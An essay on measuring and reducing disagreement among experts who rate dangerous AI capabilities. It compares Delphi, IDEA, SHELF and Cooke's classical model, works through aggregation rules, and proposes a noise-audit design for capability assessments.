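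On vulnerability and responsibility, the panel reached consensus when at least 90% of ratings were within one grade of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. The supplementary material gives 50% instead of 60%, so it is unclear whether an item with 55% on the median would qualify. Either version can miss a lot of level noise. If a third of the panel rated everything one grade higher than the rest did, every item would still pass.

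There was no consensus rule for severity because experts gave whole distributions as answers. Their average severity ratings clustered around the middle of the scale, but they disagreed sharply about the probability of a catastrophe. For dangerous capabilities, the mean probability was 21.5%, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. If all 120 experts who chose that domain answered, this interval implies a standard deviation between experts of roughly 27 percentage points. Some must have given figures far below the mean, and others probably gave more than 50%.

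Saeri and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to a lack of precedents, which makes probabilities harder to estimate for dangerous capabilities than for something like cybercrime. The scale may also have contributed, because "severe" financial losses ended at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones began at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to pick one or the other. Experts may also have had different harms in mind, such as deaths or the collapse of democracy.

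The three rounds don't give a reliable measure of occasion noise, because from the second round the questionnaires already contained each expert's earlier answers. An unchanged answer could mean that the expert had thought again and reached the same number, or that they had skipped the question. Suppose the true occasion noise is 8 and the stable pattern noise is 40, as in the invented example with three assessors and four models, and that experts leave three quarters of their answers in place without reconsidering them. An analyst comparing two rounds would estimate occasion noise at 2 and stable pattern noise at 46, because a chance error that an expert carries over looks like a lasting opinion. The answers that did change don't reliably measure occasion noise either, because the experts had seen the panel's views between rounds.

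Separating level noise from pattern noise is also difficult, because experts rated only the domains they considered themselves knowledgeable about. They chose about eight of the 24 on average, and the number of raters per domain ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The experts' choices overlap, so an analyst could estimate the differences between domains and subtract them before comparing the experts' averages. But this works only if the experts' choices are unrelated to how they would rate the domains, and people may specialise in a risk because it worries them.

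Suppose a biosecurity specialist would put the chance of catastrophe at 30% for weapons and 10% for misaligned AI, and an alignment specialist would say the reverse. If both rated both risks, each would average 20%, so their disagreement would be entirely pattern noise. If each rated only their own field, the results would show 30% for both risks and no disagreement.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially concerned about their own areas. When all the experts could choose their top three concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was 20th in the severity ratings. The two questions differ in other ways, so self-selection may not explain the difference in rank.

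Letting experts choose their domains is also a crude form of self-weighting, since each expert has full weight in some domains and none in others. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) warns that self-weighting can reward overconfidence and notes that women have ranked their own expertise lower than men have ranked theirs.

### IDEA

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds discussion between experts to Delphi. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends 10 to 20 experts with varied backgrounds. The experts first investigate the questions alone. For a probability, they give the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, and only then a best estimate, so that they don't fix on the best estimate too early. For a quantity, they also say how confident they are that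 the truth lies within their bounds.

The analyst then rescales everyone's bounds to the same confidence level, usually 80%. For example, if an expert who is 60% confident in their range gives a best estimate of 40 and a lower bound of 30, the analyst multiplies the 10-point gap by 80/60, which moves the lower bound to about 27. The experts then see a graph of the group's estimates under codenames, along with any comments. A facilitator asks what could make the true value higher or lower than people think. After the discussion, each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the analyst usually takes the mean of these.

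Discussion should be most useful when experts have understood a question differently. In one of the guide's examples, a group estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish a standard survey of a coral reef would find. All but one expert answered 0.5 or less, but the outlier raised the group's mean to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts revised their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, close to the survey's actual result of 0.14.

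Measurements of IDEA's effects mostly come from ecology. For *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, experts scored how well African wildlife survives under different land uses. In the second round, the standard error fell for 85% of vertebrate scores and 88% of plant scores. This shows that the experts' scores moved closer together, but not that they became more accurate.

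Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) could check accuracy in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* because they asked about future measurements of the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups, and 58 stayed for the second round. Of the 44 who revised a best estimate, 36 became more accurate. The groups gained less, with six of the eight becoming slightly more accurate overall. In the median group, only 52% of the changes to its average were improvements (interval 44% to 60%).

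### SHELF

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) uses behavioural aggregation. Experts begin with a short course in probability and then give their own judgements. *Had enough of experts?* (2024) describes two common formats. In the roulette method, an expert places chips in bins to build a histogram. Putting five of 20 chips in the "20% to 30%" bin gives that range a 25% chance. In the quartile method, the expert answers a series of questions that divide the possible values into ranges they consider equally likely. The experts then compare their judgements with a facilitator's help and agree on a single distribution.

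*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports a medical case study in which the experts with lower estimates raised them after a colleague explained the different types of motor neurone disease. Discussion should reduce stable pattern noise in this way, by giving experts relevant information they had not considered. The group's distribution had a single peak and was narrower than the one from Cooke's method. It may have been narrower because the experts had learned something, or because talking had made them overconfident.

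A consensus distribution contains no disagreement, so an analyst can't calculate level noise or pattern noise from it. Only the experts' initial judgements show how much they disagreed. Another panel might also have agreed on a different distribution, as the panels of grant reviewers did, and an analyst can't estimate the size of that difference from a single SHELF meeting.

### Agreement without accuracy

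The main criticism of discussion and feedback is that they can make experts agree more without making them more accurate. Suppose three experts see their average and each moves halfway towards it. The average and its error stay the same, but the gaps between the experts halve, so the system noise, which is a variance, falls by three quarters, from 73 to about 18 in the invented example. Anyone who treated the revised answers as independent would calculate a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average, when the true figure is still 4.9.

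The individual experts would probably become more accurate, because a panel's average is usually closer to the truth than a typical member's estimate. In the reef study, individuals improved much more than the groups did, possibly because much of the error they corrected would have averaged out in the groups anyway.

Discussion can also make the average worse, if a persuasive member convinces the others of something false. Averaging works best when experts' errors are independent. If *V* is the system noise and *ρ* is the correlation between any two experts' errors, the error variance of the average of *n* experts is:

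(V / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With V = 73 and ten independent experts, the standard error is 2.7 points. With a correlation of 0.3 between experts, it is 5.2 points, and adding more experts can't reduce it below 4.7.

IDEA's designers reply that their protocol does not seek consensus. The facilitator encourages experts to question one another's evidence, and because the second estimates are private, nobody has to defend a number or give way in public. Hanea and colleagues accept that discussion may make errors more dependent, but argue that extra information and clearer questions more than make up for this. They tested the protocol in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, in which 150 participants between them answered 155 questions about world events. They report that the correlation between members' answers was effectively the same before and after discussion,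 and that most participants became more accurate. Those who commented more and shared more material also scored better, but they may have known more to begin with.

Neither the tournament nor the reef study had a control group that revised its answers without discussion, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the question a second time. Private second answers don't guarantee independence. In SaferAI's cyber pilot, which used IDEA, answers converged within each of the two discussion groups, but the groups remained far apart.

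Keeping experts apart does not guarantee that their errors are independent. In the reef study, before anyone had talked, the average of all 58 participants was about as accurate as that of a typical group of five to nine. If their errors had been independent, the larger average should have been clearly better. The participants probably shared some errors, perhaps because they had read the same reports. Capability assessors who all rely on one lab's test results can share errors in the same way.

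### Cooke's classical model

In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts answer two sets of questions individually and do not discuss their answers. One set contains the questions of interest, and the other contains calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organiser already knows or will soon learn.

Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* explains that an expert's weight depends on two scores. The calibration score measures how well the expert's stated probabilities match what happened. If an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each of 20 quantities, about one true value should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and 50th, nine between the 50th and 95th, and one above the 95th. The information score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise do well by giving very wide ones.

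Weighting experts by their calibration scores should reduce the effect of level noise on the final answer, because someone who consistently guesses too high will score poorly and lose influence. It can do the same for stable pattern noise if the calibration questions cover the topics on which experts differ. An expert who misjudges biological risks will keep their full weight if the calibration questions they answer are only about cyber risks.

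Uneven weights give up some of the benefit of averaging. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) notes that performance weighting often gives all the weight to a few experts, and in many cases to just one. If the three assessors in the invented example are equally good, equal weights give a standard error of 4.9 points. Weights of 80%, 10% and 10% raise it to 6.9, and giving one assessor all the weight raises it to 8.5. The favoured experts have to be considerably better than the rest to make up for the larger error.

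Weighting experts by their performance on test questions often seems to work better than weighting them equally. Hanea and colleagues cite a review of 73 professional elicitations in which performance weights beat equal weights in 54, but in their own tournament the gain was slight and not statistically significant. Opponents of the method, including Bolger and Rowe, argue that lasting differences between experts are too hard to measure, which would mean the weights mostly reflect luck on the test questions.

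Other ways of choosing weights have less support. In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between accuracy and either self-rated expertise or years of experience.

### Comparing aggregation rules

The formula used to combine experts' answers can matter as much as the elicitation protocol. Suppose five experts put the chance that a model would enable a certain attack at 1%, 4%, 15%, 20% and 60%. The table shows the combined estimate under four rules, and how it changes when one expert gives a more extreme answer. The performance weights are 60% for the expert who said 4%, 30% for the one who said 15%, 10% for the one who said 20%, and zero for the other two.

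| Rule | Original estimates | Lowest is 0.01% instead of 1% | Highest is 90% instead of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20% | 19.8% | 26% |
| Median | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Mean of log-odds | 10.9% | 4.6% | 14.9% |
| Performance weights | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.9% |

If a lab's threshold were 10%, the original estimates would put the model above it under the first three rules and below it under the fourth. The performance-weighted result depends heavily on who did well on the test. If the expert who said 60% had earned the largest weight instead of the one who said 4%, the result would be 42.5%.

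The mean is sensitive to high outliers, which is appropriate if the outlier may be right and expected harm matters most, but not if the expert who gave it misread the question. The median would have worked well for the starfish question, since the median estimate was already 0.5 or less before the discussion. Averaging log-odds gives very low estimates a lot of influence, so an expert who writes 0.01% to mean "very unlikely" can more than halve the panel's answer.

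The right rule for combining estimates also depends on whether the experts have separate evidence. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) considers two experts who put the chance of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If each has independent evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely, the two sets of evidence reinforce each other, and Bayes' theorem gives a combined probability of 4.2%, starting from even odds. If both have read the same articles, there is only one set of evidence, and Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which here means averaging the log-odds and gives about 17%. Assessors who read the same system card are closer to the second case, so treating them as independent would make the risk look much too low.

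### Calibration questions for harms without precedent

There have been no AI-enabled pandemics, so organisers cannot test experts on past death tolls. They can instead test experts on measurable quantities in their field, as nuclear safety researchers have done when studying extremely rare disasters. Cooke (2007) describes a large study for the European Union and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on the consequences of accidents at nuclear power plants, in which seven of the ten expert panels answered calibration questions.

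For AI, suitable questions could include the results of a completed but unpublished uplift trial, or a new model's score on a virology test. Parry and colleagues came close to this when they collected forecasts before the results of their laboratory trial. Scoring those forecasts would have increased the superforecasters' weight and reduced the virologists'. But one trial provides only a few questions, and the chance of a major outbreak also depends on whether anyone would attempt an attack and how governments would respond, which a laboratory trial does not test.

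Very small probabilities are especially hard to check. Suppose two experts each assign a 1% probability to 100 different events, and the true rates are 1% for the first expert's events and 3% for the second's. On average, one of the first expert's events and three of the second's would occur, a difference that chance could easily hide. AI also changes quickly, so an expert who was well calibrated about the models of 2025 may misjudge those of 2027. Calibration questions also take time to write and answer, which could discourage specialists who are already hard to recruit.

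Performance weights are easier to defend for some parts of a risk estimate than for others. An organiser could use them to estimate the chance that novices complete a laboratory procedure, where trials can provide test questions, and use equal weights to estimate the chance that someone attempts an attack. The organiser would have to ask experts about each step separately, as SaferAI did in its ransomware study.

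## How to run a noise audit of capability assessments

An organisation can't tell whether a new elicitation protocol has reduced the noise in its assessments unless it measured that noise beforehand. A noise audit measures it by having several assessors independently judge the same cases. No published audit appears to cover dangerous capability ratings of actual models, so anyone designing one has to borrow methods from other fields.

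### The insurance audit

The best-known audit took place at a large insurance company that Kahneman was advising. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise* dates it to 2015 and says that 48 underwriters, the staff who set premiums, took part. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein report that executives wrote five realistic cases for the underwriters and five for the claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost. Each employee judged two or three cases alone, without knowing that the study was about disagreement.

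The researchers also asked executives how much two competent employees' figures would differ, as a percentage of their average. Most said 10% or less, and the median answer from 828 senior executives across many industries was also 10%. The actual median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters. At 55%, one underwriter would charge $9,500 and the other $16,700. One executive put the annual cost of noise in underwriting at hundreds of millions of dollars.

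The company hadn't noticed the problem because each case normally went to one employee, so nobody saw what a colleague would have charged. Some organisations prefer not to know how much their staff disagree. The book describes a school that used to hide the first reader's rating of each application from the second reader, but stopped because the readers disagreed too often. An outside evaluator who reads a lab's verdict before reaching their own is in the same position as a second reader who can see the first rating.

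Two later audits used the same approach. An investment company asked 42 of its experts to value a share from the same one-page description, and the median difference between their valuations was 41%. In AI, Kejriwal and colleagues found enough noise in the human labels of two benchmarks to change the measured performance of both people and ChatGPT.

The insurance company's percentages measure total system noise, so they don't show how much came from underwriters who generally set high premiums. Expressing differences as a percentage of the average would also work poorly for probabilities. Estimates of 1% and 2% differ by 67% of their average, while estimates of 40% and 41% differ by only 2.5%. A capability audit should instead report differences in percentage points and in log-odds.

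### The book's procedure

The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* summarises the procedure from the book's appendix:

1. The organisation appoints a project manager, experts on the subject, and a senior sponsor who is accountable for the quality of the judgements.
2. The experts write cases that closely resemble the real work.
3. They also write a questionnaire, which participants fill in after judging all the cases, about which facts mattered most and how their judgements compare with the average.
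4. Before the audit starts, the organisation's leaders raise any objections to the cases, predict how much people will disagree, and commit to accepting the results.
5. Participants judge the cases separately but at the same time, perhaps over half a day. The organisers promise anonymity and describe the audit only as a study of decision-making.
6. The team measures the noise, looks for its causes in the questionnaires, and recommends changes.

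The fourth step makes it harder for leaders to dismiss an embarrassing result by criticising the cases afterwards, but it doesn't guarantee that they will act. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Kahneman said that organisations are usually surprised by their results, but nothing happens "unless there is a lot of energy behind this".

Analysing old ratings would be cheaper than running an audit, but it gives less certain answers. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) analysed 239,521 ratings that biomedical experts had given to published papers. It attributed 11.5% of the variance to differences in severity, 49.5% to experts weighting a paper's qualities differently, and only 7% to the papers and journals. However, the experts chose which papers to rate, and there were only about 1.2 ratings per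 paper. The experts also chose the labels, such as "new finding", that the analysis used to describe each paper's qualities, so some of the apparent difference in weighting could come from experts using the labels differently. An audit avoids these problems by giving everyone the same cases.

### A design for capability assessments

A capability audit could use 12 evidence files, covering four models in three areas of risk: biological, chemical and cyber. Each file would contain test results, transcripts and details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities. It would end with a precise question, such as "What is the chance that five novices with the model would complete a specified attack within six months?"

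Sixteen assessors, two from each of eight organisations, would rate every file separately and in random order. A few months later they would receive eight more files, four of them new and four disguised copies of earlier ones. If each file takes two hours, an assessor would spend 40 hours on the audit.

Each feature of the design separates sources of disagreement that would otherwise be mixed together:

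| Feature | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Fixed evidence files | Disagreement that does not come from seeing different evidence |
| A crossed design | Level noise, separately from pattern noise |
| Several models and areas of risk | Whether assessors disagree about particular models or whole areas |
| Two assessors per organisation | Whether colleagues share a tendency to rate high or low |
| Disguised repeats | Occasion noise, separately from stable pattern noise |
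| A second arm with separate evidence | Disagreement added by testing the model differently |

The book's half-day session can't measure occasion noise, because nobody judges the same case on different days. Spreading the files over several sittings also helps to detect moods that affect a whole session. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026) found such an effect when an AI model graded banking presentations. Scores given in the same session tended to shift together, which raised the uncertainty in the average change between two rounds of grading to 3.2 points, compared with 1.9 if the errors had been independent. The 3.2 figure is rough, since it comes from only two comparisons.

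Repeat ratings are much cheaper when the assessors are AI models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and excessive agreement in Google's Gemini models, had each of three AI judges score 1,200 responses three times. About half of the noise came from differences between the judges, including their disagreements about particular responses, and 46% came from the same judge giving the same response different scores. The researchers could not have worked this out from their original scores, because they had not kept the individual votes. A capability audit should keep every rating, even if it publishes only averages.

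In the second arm, eight more assessors, one from each organisation, would test some of the same models themselves. They would have the same access, time and computing budget but would not see the prepared files. If system noise were 141 squared percentage points with fixed files and 240 when assessors gathered their own evidence, then gathering evidence separately would have added about 99.

The extra noise could arise because some assessors found stronger evidence of danger, or because assessors who expected danger both searched harder and interpreted the results more severely. The organisers could distinguish these explanations by having the assessors exchange evidence. If everyone gives a higher rating after reading one assessor's file than after reading another's, the files differ.

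### Confidential evidence, recognisable models and memory

Labs may refuse to share transcripts that contain dangerous information or trade secrets. Assessors could read these on a secure computer at the lab or at a government institute. If some assessors can see only a redacted version, everyone in the main audit should use that version. The organisers could separately give the full version to a random half of the assessors with clearance, to see how much the redactions change the ratings.

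The organisers can publish the ratings under code names for the assessors without releasing the evidence. In a small field, readers may still guess that the assessor with the highest ratings is a well-known critic. An independent statistician could instead hold the individual ratings and publish only the variance components.

Assessors may also recognise a model from its scores, and some will work for the company that made it. Removing names, dates and distinctive formatting helps, but removing too much would make the file unrealistic. After the last rating, the organisers can ask the assessors which model they think each file described. The crossed design also lets the organisers check for favouritism. If a developer's staff rate other companies' models 2 points below the panel average and their own company's model 12 points below it, their general leniency explains only 2 of those 12 points.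 The other 10 may come from loyalty to their employer or from knowledge of the model that isn't in the file.

To make the disguised repeats harder to recognise, the organisers can change the model's code name, rearrange the sections and put the repeats among new files. They shouldn't reword the evidence, since an assessor might reasonably respond to the new wording. At the end, they can ask assessors which files seemed familiar and check whether the ratings of those files changed less.

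A longer delay before assessors see a file again makes them less likely to remember it, but it also leaves more time for news to change their views. The analyst should therefore remove any change common to all the assessors before estimating occasion noise. The organisers should tell the assessors afterwards that some files were repeats. Experienced evaluators will probably guess the purpose of the study, so it would be better to say at the start that it concerns consistency and conceal only which files are repeats.

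### How many assessors

The first round of SaferAI's cyber pilot gives planning values of 78 squared percentage points for level noise and 63 for pattern noise. These values come from dangerous capability ratings, but the rated models were hypothetical and there were only five experts.

A single rating therefore has a noise variance of 141. By the decision-study formula, the average rating of *n* independent assessors has an error variance of 141 / *n*. A standard error below 3 points requires an error variance below 9, so *n* must be more than 141 / 9 = 15.7. With 16 assessors, the standard error would be 2.97 points.

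Sixteen assessors would also give a more precise estimate of level noise. With 12 files each, the rough 95% interval around an estimate of 78 would run from about 40 to 200, compared with 20 to 740 in the pilot. The four disguised repeats per assessor would provide 64 pairs of ratings, and the interval for occasion noise would then run from about 0.7 to 1.5 times the estimate.

All of these calculations assume that the assessors are independent. Suppose they instead discuss the files in groups before rating them, and that 70 of the 141 comes from influences that everyone in a group shares. The other 71 still averages out across all 16 people, but the shared part averages out only across groups. With *g* groups, the error variance is:

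70 / *g* + 71 / 16

| Arrangement | Error variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 independent assessors | 8.8 | 3.0 points |
| 4 groups of 4 | 21.9 | 4.7 points |
| 2 groups of 8 | 39.4 | 6.3 points |
| 1 group of 16 | 74.4 | 8.6 points |

Adding people to the existing groups would barely reduce the standard error. With two groups, it would be 5.9 points even if each had unlimited members. Getting it below 3 points would take nine groups of eight, or 72 people.

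The single group would also look more precise than it is, because the analyst would see only the 71 squared points of variation within the group and calculate a standard error of 2.1 points, a quarter of the true figure. To limit shared influences, the design includes several organisations and collects ratings before any discussion. The assessors can still talk afterwards and rate the files again, as in the IDEA protocol, but the audit should use their first ratings.

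### How often noise changes the verdict

Suppose the true chance of a successful attack is 5 percentage points above or below a lab's threshold. A single assessor's ratings have a standard deviation of 11.9 points. If the errors are unbiased and follow a bell curve, that assessor will put the model on the wrong side of the threshold 34% of the time. The average of five independent assessors has a standard error of 5.3 points and will be on the wrong side 17% of the time. With 16 assessors, this falls to 5%.

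Five assessors who share a group influence of the size assumed above would be wrong 29% of the time, only slightly less often than one assessor working alone.

Two equally good panels can also reach opposite verdicts. With the planning values, two independent panels of five would disagree about this model 29% of the time. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) describes the same effect in scientific reviewing, where two panels can apply the same cutoff to the same papers and accept different ones. A lab that could choose between two panels after seeing their ratings could often find one that supported the verdict it wanted.

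### Acting on the highest rating

A cautious lab might see no need to reduce noise, because it will strengthen its safeguards whenever any assessor puts a model above the threshold. This rule rarely misses a dangerous model. If the true chance is 5 points above the threshold, all five assessors will put it below the threshold only 0.4% of the time.

The highest rating depends heavily on noise. The highest of five ratings will be about 14 points above the truth on average, even if the assessors have no bias. If a model is actually 20 points below the threshold, there is a 21% chance that at least one of the five assessors will rate it above the threshold. With 16 assessors the chance rises to 53%, so a lab that acts on the highest rating becomes stricter when it consults more people, without anyone deciding that it should.

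The lab could instead average the ratings and act when the average is above a cutoff set 10 points below the threshold. With five assessors, this rule would miss the model 5 points above the threshold 0.2% of the time and raise a false alarm about the model 20 points below it 3% of the time. Both error rates are lower than under the rule that uses the highest rating, and the safety margin is explicit.

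A lone high rating may be right, so a lab could use the average rating for its default verdict but require the panel to examine the reasons for any very high rating before the lab releases the model.

### Criticism of *Noise*

Critics of the book *Noise* accept that people's judgements vary but question its evidence and whether reducing the variation is always worthwhile. In *Gaurav Sood's review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*, the statistician Andrew Gelman agrees with Sood that the topic is important but that the recommendations are based on a selective and uncritical reading of often weak studies. Gelman's example is research suggesting that people order differently depending on whether a menu lists the calories to the left or right of the food.

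Kahneman was also cautious about the book's recommendations. In *Try to design an approach to making a judgment* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), he called the book "premature" and said that a fair amount of its advice on reducing noise was speculative because nobody had tested it. This criticism applies more to the remedies than to the audit, since an organisation can measure how much its assessors differ without knowing whether the remedies work. It can then run a second audit to find out whether a remedy has worked for its own assessors.

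Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021) objects that the error equation treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. The book itself gives the example of a lift manufacturer, for whom underestimating a lift's maximum load is expensive but overestimating it would be catastrophic. Prospect argues that everyone moving to the same wrong answer could be worse than a spread of answers that includes the right one. Missing a dangerous capability may likewise do far more harm than a false alarm. That is a reason to set a lower threshold or a wider safety margin, as in the averaging rule above, but not to leave the verdict to whichever assessor happens to be available.

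### When disagreement is useful

The economist John Kay objects more broadly in a 2021 review of the book. He argues that judges can legitimately give different sentences because they weigh deterrence, retribution and reform differently, and that varied judgements help a society to learn. He partly blames the financial crisis on bankers and regulators who replaced experienced judgement with risk models derived from outdated data. If every AI lab adopted the same method for rating biological risk, one mistake in it could mislead them all.

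Kahneman partly agreed, telling Behavioral Scientist that noise is mainly a problem when an organisation wants to speak with one voice, and that a team of people with different expertise shouldn't make identical partial judgements. A lab could apply this distinction by encouraging its evaluators to look for different dangers and test models in different ways, while expecting them to interpret the same results similarly.

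An audit shows where assessors differ without requiring them to agree. The questionnaires may show whether some assessors should reread a transcript or the organisers should clarify the question. Kay's objection does apply to an organisation that treats a smaller spread as proof of better judgement.

### Shared mistakes

A panel with little noise can still be wrong. Suppose a model is 5 points above the threshold, but all the assessors share a bias that lowers their ratings by 10 points. One assessor will put the model on the wrong side of the threshold 66% of the time, a panel of five 83% of the time, and a panel of 16 95% of the time. Larger panels do worse because averaging removes the random errors that sometimes led to the right verdict.

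Shared bias is hard to identify even when the ratings can be compared with a reference. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) examined 2,351 comparisons between pairs of AI answers, each with one user's vote on which was better. Three AI judges all disagreed with the user in 15.8% of the comparisons, whereas 3.5% would be expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may have shared a bias, or some users may have voted for an answer that most people would consider worse.

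A capability audit could include a few calibration questions like those in Cooke's model, based on completed trials whose results the assessors haven't seen. If most assessors err in the same direction, they probably share a bias about that kind of task.

### Rules that suppress judgement

After finding a lot of noise, an organisation may introduce a detailed scoring guide. American sentencing shows that rules can reduce noise. The book cites the legal scholar Crystal Yang's study of nearly 400,000 sentences. While federal guidelines were mandatory, a relatively harsh judge gave sentences 2.8 months longer than an average judge. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, the difference doubled, and the gap between the sentences of Black and white defendants also grew. But in a survey, 75% of judges wanted advisory guidelines and only 3% wanted mandatory ones.

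Kahneman acknowledged to Issues in Science and Technology that uniform procedures can demoralise people and create bureaucracy. In capability assessments, a guide written for last year's models may also lack a category for a new ability. Assessors who follow it closely could then agree on a low score while overlooking the most worrying evidence.

Kahneman's preferred approach leaves more room for judgement. Assessors score each aspect of a case separately, using facts where possible, and form an overall view only at the end. He would also let them depart from the usual weighting when a single fact is decisive. A capability scoring guide could allow this if assessors explain their reasons in writing.

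The organisers can test whether a guide is too rigid by planting a danger it doesn't mention in one of the audit files. For example, a transcript might show the model finding an unfamiliar way around a laboratory bottleneck. If assessors without the guide notice the danger and those with it don't, the guide has reduced noise but made assessors miss a real risk.
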